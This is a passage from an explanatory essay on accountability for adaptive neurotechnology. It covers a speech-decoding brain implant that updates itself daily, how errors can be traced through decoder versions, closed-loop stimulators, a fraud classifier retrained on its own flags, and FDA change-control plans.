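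Each day, the speech decoder began updating itself after five or six new sentences. It trained on about two-thirds of them and kept the rest as a test. Each round of training mixed that day's sentences with some from three earlier days, so that one bad day could not dominate. The system kept a new version only if it did better on the test sentences. Before each session, the researchers trained the decoder on older recordings, using copied sentences and sentences from daily life that Harrell had confirmed as correct.

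This is safer than counting silence as agreement. Still, Harrell confirmed only about two-thirds of his sentences, either immediately or after correcting them, so the decoder could not learn from the rest. In written answers published with the study, he said that he usually skipped the correction screen when a sentence was too wrong to fix. He suspected that most of his completely wrong sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word", and he had noticed that the decoder did worse on sentences of three words or fewer. If he is right, the decoder had the fewest usable examples of his shortest sentences and of those he worded most carefully.

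### Whose learning was it?

People can also shift their brain activity towards what a decoder accepts. Suppose a decoder sends a woman's cursor 10 degrees too far to the right. She can learn to aim further left, or the decoder can learn to turn its output left. If she removes a fraction p of the error in one session, and the decoder removes a fraction d of it in the same session, then

remaining error = (1 − p − d) × 10 degrees

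Suppose a cursor veers 10 degrees to the right, and the person and the decoder both correct for it. If each removes half the error, the cursor goes straight, but if each removes all of it, the cursor veers 10 degrees to the left. They could go on overcorrecting day after day. Designers can avoid this by letting the decoder adapt slowly, or only at set times.

Good performance alone is not enough to tell whether the person or the decoder did most of the learning. If a user's cursor initially goes 10 degrees off course, it will end up going straight whether she corrects 8 degrees and the decoder 2, or the reverse. A researcher could distinguish these cases by running her current brain activity through the original decoder, and her original activity through the current one. If she did most of the learning, the cursor would miss by 2 degrees in the first test and 8 in the second. Her skill would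 then be fitted to that particular decoder, and she might lose some of it when the manufacturer replaced the decoder.

Comparisons from Harrell's case come close to this test. On his first day, Card and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of his attempted speech to train a decoder that reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. Harrell had little time to learn a new skill in half an hour, so the decoder probably did most of the learning.

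Later he changed how he spoke, gradually switching from producing sound, which tired him, to moving his face silently. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In copying tests, accuracy was above 99 per cent with sound and 96.5 per cent without, so he moved towards a method that the decoder read slightly less accurately. The researchers had encouraged him to do whatever felt natural and sustainable. His brain activity differed between the two methods, according to the reviewers' file published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, and the decoder had to adapt to his choice.

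Harrell's control of the cursor is harder to interpret. He began by trying to move his hand as if it held a mouse, but later stopped thinking about movement and relied on "intuition". The study does not show whether the decoder's responses shaped this skill or practice made the same command automatic.

About 600 days after the operation, the researchers replaced the speech decoder's neural network with a different type and saw no temporary drop in accuracy. A reviewer found this surprising and asked whether Harrell had been given time to practise. The researchers say accuracy held because he attempts a sentence without steering each word by what appears on the screen, so he has little opportunity to fit his speech to one network's quirks. That is plausible, but they did not test the switch formally. The new network had also been trained on his past recordings, including any habits he had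 picked up from using the old one.

More of his sentences were correct in later months. Over the same period, he practised and the researchers changed decoders, fixed bugs and improved the correction screen, so it is impossible to tell from the trend alone how much of the improvement came from his practice and how much from their changes.

### Tracking down one wrong word

Suppose the invented speaker attempts "can't" and the screen displays "can". There are at least five possible causes:

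- *An unclear signal.* She was tired and her attempt produced a weak pattern.
- *Drift.* The pattern was clear, but it no longer matches the one the decoder learned.
- *The prior.* The signal favoured "can't", but the language model outweighed it.
- *The last update.* This morning's version learned from false labels.
- *A habit.* An earlier decoder worked better when she cut words short, and she now barely attempts the final "t".

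An investigator can separate some of these by replaying the stored signal through earlier versions of the decoder and through versions with one part changed.

| Result of the replay | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's version displays "can't" | The last update |
| The current version displays "can't" once the prior is weakened | The prior |
| A version recalibrated that day on known sentences displays "can't" | Drift |
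| Every version displays "can" | An unclear signal or a habit |

One replay proves little, because an older version of the decoder may get a word right by luck and two causes may combine. An investigator would want to replay a hundred similar sentences.

To reproduce one word exactly, the researchers would also need the right version of the decoder, the statistics it used and the preceding text, as well as the brain signal. Harrell's decoder adjusted each recording using statistics from the 5 to 20 attempts before it, and from day 361, the language model also took his recent sentences into account. The background training could run up to 50 short rounds in a session, each of which might produce a new version. Whenever Harrell turned on privacy mode, he also made a later investigation impossible.

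Even a complete archive would not be enough to identify a habit, because the stored signal already contains the shortened word. Replaying it cannot show how she would have spoken if a different decoder had responded to her for the past six months. Asking her to attempt the word in several ways might help, but every version of the test relies on her to say which word she attempted.

On day 412, the home-use researchers fixed a major bug of this kind in the speech decoder's background recalibration, and accuracy in daily use rose immediately. The timeline of changes in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives the date of the repair but not when the fault began. Before the repair, Harrell could reasonably have blamed the extra mistakes on fatigue or on his own speech.

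### Devices that change the state they read

Some implants stimulate the brain in response to what they record. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) discusses one for epilepsy that detects signs of a coming seizure and delivers a current to prevent it. The device could do this without alerting the patient, or it could show her a light that turns from green to red as the risk rises, so that she can, for example, get off her bicycle.

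Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that the warning gives her more autonomy and more responsibility. If she ignores a red light and rides into someone, she may be held responsible. Without the light, she is responsible for accepting the implant but not for the consequences of a particular seizure. They compare this with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13 per cent of patients received unnecessary shocks, which they could not prevent.

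If the algorithm learns, its engineers may be unable to predict what it will do. Kellmeyer and colleagues conclude that such a device has some autonomy, and they see a gap in accountability. They also mention the reply that an engineer decided how much to leave to the algorithm. For tracing, this reply seems right, because a person can be held responsible for releasing a device whose behaviour nobody can predict, just as someone can be held responsible for letting an untrained dog loose in a park.

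In *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, Rainey (2024) stresses that the user decides to switch such a device on but then "*undergoes*" its activity, with no say in the timing or strength of the stimulation. He imagines a collision between two drivers who both wear devices meant to improve concentration. Both deny blame, Smith on the grounds that his device made him exceptionally careful and Jones on the grounds that his was influencing his brain. Both drivers chose to wear the device, so the better question is what each could have foreseen when he put it on.

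The user of a speech decoder can compare its output with what she meant to say, but a stimulator may alter the judgement its user would need in order to object. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient with depression who agrees to an implant that adapts its stimulation to her mood. It is meant to act on the same serotonin system as her antidepressants, but after several months the algorithm starts to stimulate the brain's reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode but leaves her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Even if she has an off switch, she may see no reason to use it in that state.

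Tesink and colleagues argue that her consent to an adaptive device did not cover this, just as permission to remove a cyst does not allow a surgeon to carry out a second, non-urgent procedure while the patient is asleep. They say that whether anyone has violated her rights depends partly on what the device is. If it counts as a separate moral agent, in a minimal sense they assume for the sake of argument, the device itself may have violated them. If it has become part of her own agency, the euphoria is no more a violation than an unwanted memory.

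Her complaint seems equally good in both cases, which is a reason to look elsewhere for the wrong. Tracing means identifying who allowed the device to stimulate circuits outside the treatment plan. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or doctor violates her rights, because each has less and less control as the algorithm learns. They add that waiting for a doctor's approval may be too slow in an emergency. But a designer can fix in advance which circuits the device may stimulate and how strongly, and the algorithm can then act instantly within those limits.

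Replay is also less useful here. An earlier version of the algorithm would have stimulated the brain differently, and the brain would have produced a different signal, which the stored recording does not contain.

### Classifiers retrained on decisions they influenced

The benefits classifier, which flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, can create the same kind of loop. Suppose the agency investigates only flagged claims, counts all others as honest, and retrains the classifier on the results. The 40 fraudulent claims it missed are then labeled honest in the training data. A careful fraudster who meets every deadline and never moves house was already hard to catch, and the new version is trained on even more examples of people like him labeled honest.

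The problem is worse if the agency uses the caseworkers' decisions as labels and the caseworkers confirm every flag. The training data then contain 650 claims labelled as fraud, 490 of which are honest. The old classifier is right every time when measured against these labels, because it produced them.

The agency could break the loop by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, much as a decoder's engineers can return to known targets. But only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 500 would include about two of them, and about 498 honest people would be investigated.

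### Who answers for an update?

When a system keeps changing, someone has to meet the tracing condition for each version. An engineer who understood last year's decoder may know little about the version that decodes a sentence incorrectly today.

Someone therefore has to keep a record of versions. The timeline from the home-use study, which dates and describes about 30 software changes, is a good start. A fuller record would also cover the automatic updates, and would name who approved each deliberate change and who set the rules for the automatic ones. In *Behind the Paper*, Card says Harrell used the system with no researcher in the room and no extensive daily recalibration. But the researchers still decided when to replace a decoder or change the language model.

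Harrell had some say in these changes. The researchers added the "one word wrong" rating at his request, and he could adjust the cursor's speed and click sensitivity. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) describes a long process of designing the interface together with one user.

Asking a user to consent to each of 50 small updates a day is impractical. She could give general consent to routine recalibration, and the manufacturer could ask again before any change that affects which words she can easily produce or how she has to attempt them. She could also choose a set of test sentences, including refusals and the names of her family, and record herself attempting them every few weeks. The system would reject any update that did worse on those sentences, so it would catch a decoder that could no longer recognize "can't", even if overall accuracy had risen.

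Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also specify whether the device makes each change automatically and whether the change is the same for every user.

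Such a plan could cover the nightly recalibration of one person's decoder within tested limits. It would give regulators much of what tracing requires, because someone has to think through the changes before they happen. The plan sets out what the manufacturer may change, but it does not establish whether a particular user agreed, and it does not require a named person for each update. It also applies to devices on the market, whereas Harrell's was experimental, and the researchers had to get their research permit amended before his care partners could start the system on their own.

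### More accurate, but harder to know

The case for adaptation is strongest for someone like Harrell. A fixed decoder would probably have lost accuracy as his signals drifted, and it might have required him to keep using the tiring way of speaking it was first trained on. Updates let him choose an easier one. When updates make the right word appear more often, the system responds better to what he is trying to say, as tracking requires.

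On the other hand, each update may make a user's knowledge of her decoder's faults out of date. If she could return to an earlier version, she would know its old mistakes, but after six months of drift it might also make new ones.

This problem arises even when an update is a clear improvement. Suppose she has spent a year saying "It is impossible for me to" because her decoder drops negatives, and then an update fixes the fault. If nobody tells her, she will keep avoiding "can't", and the decoder will collect no new examples of the word.
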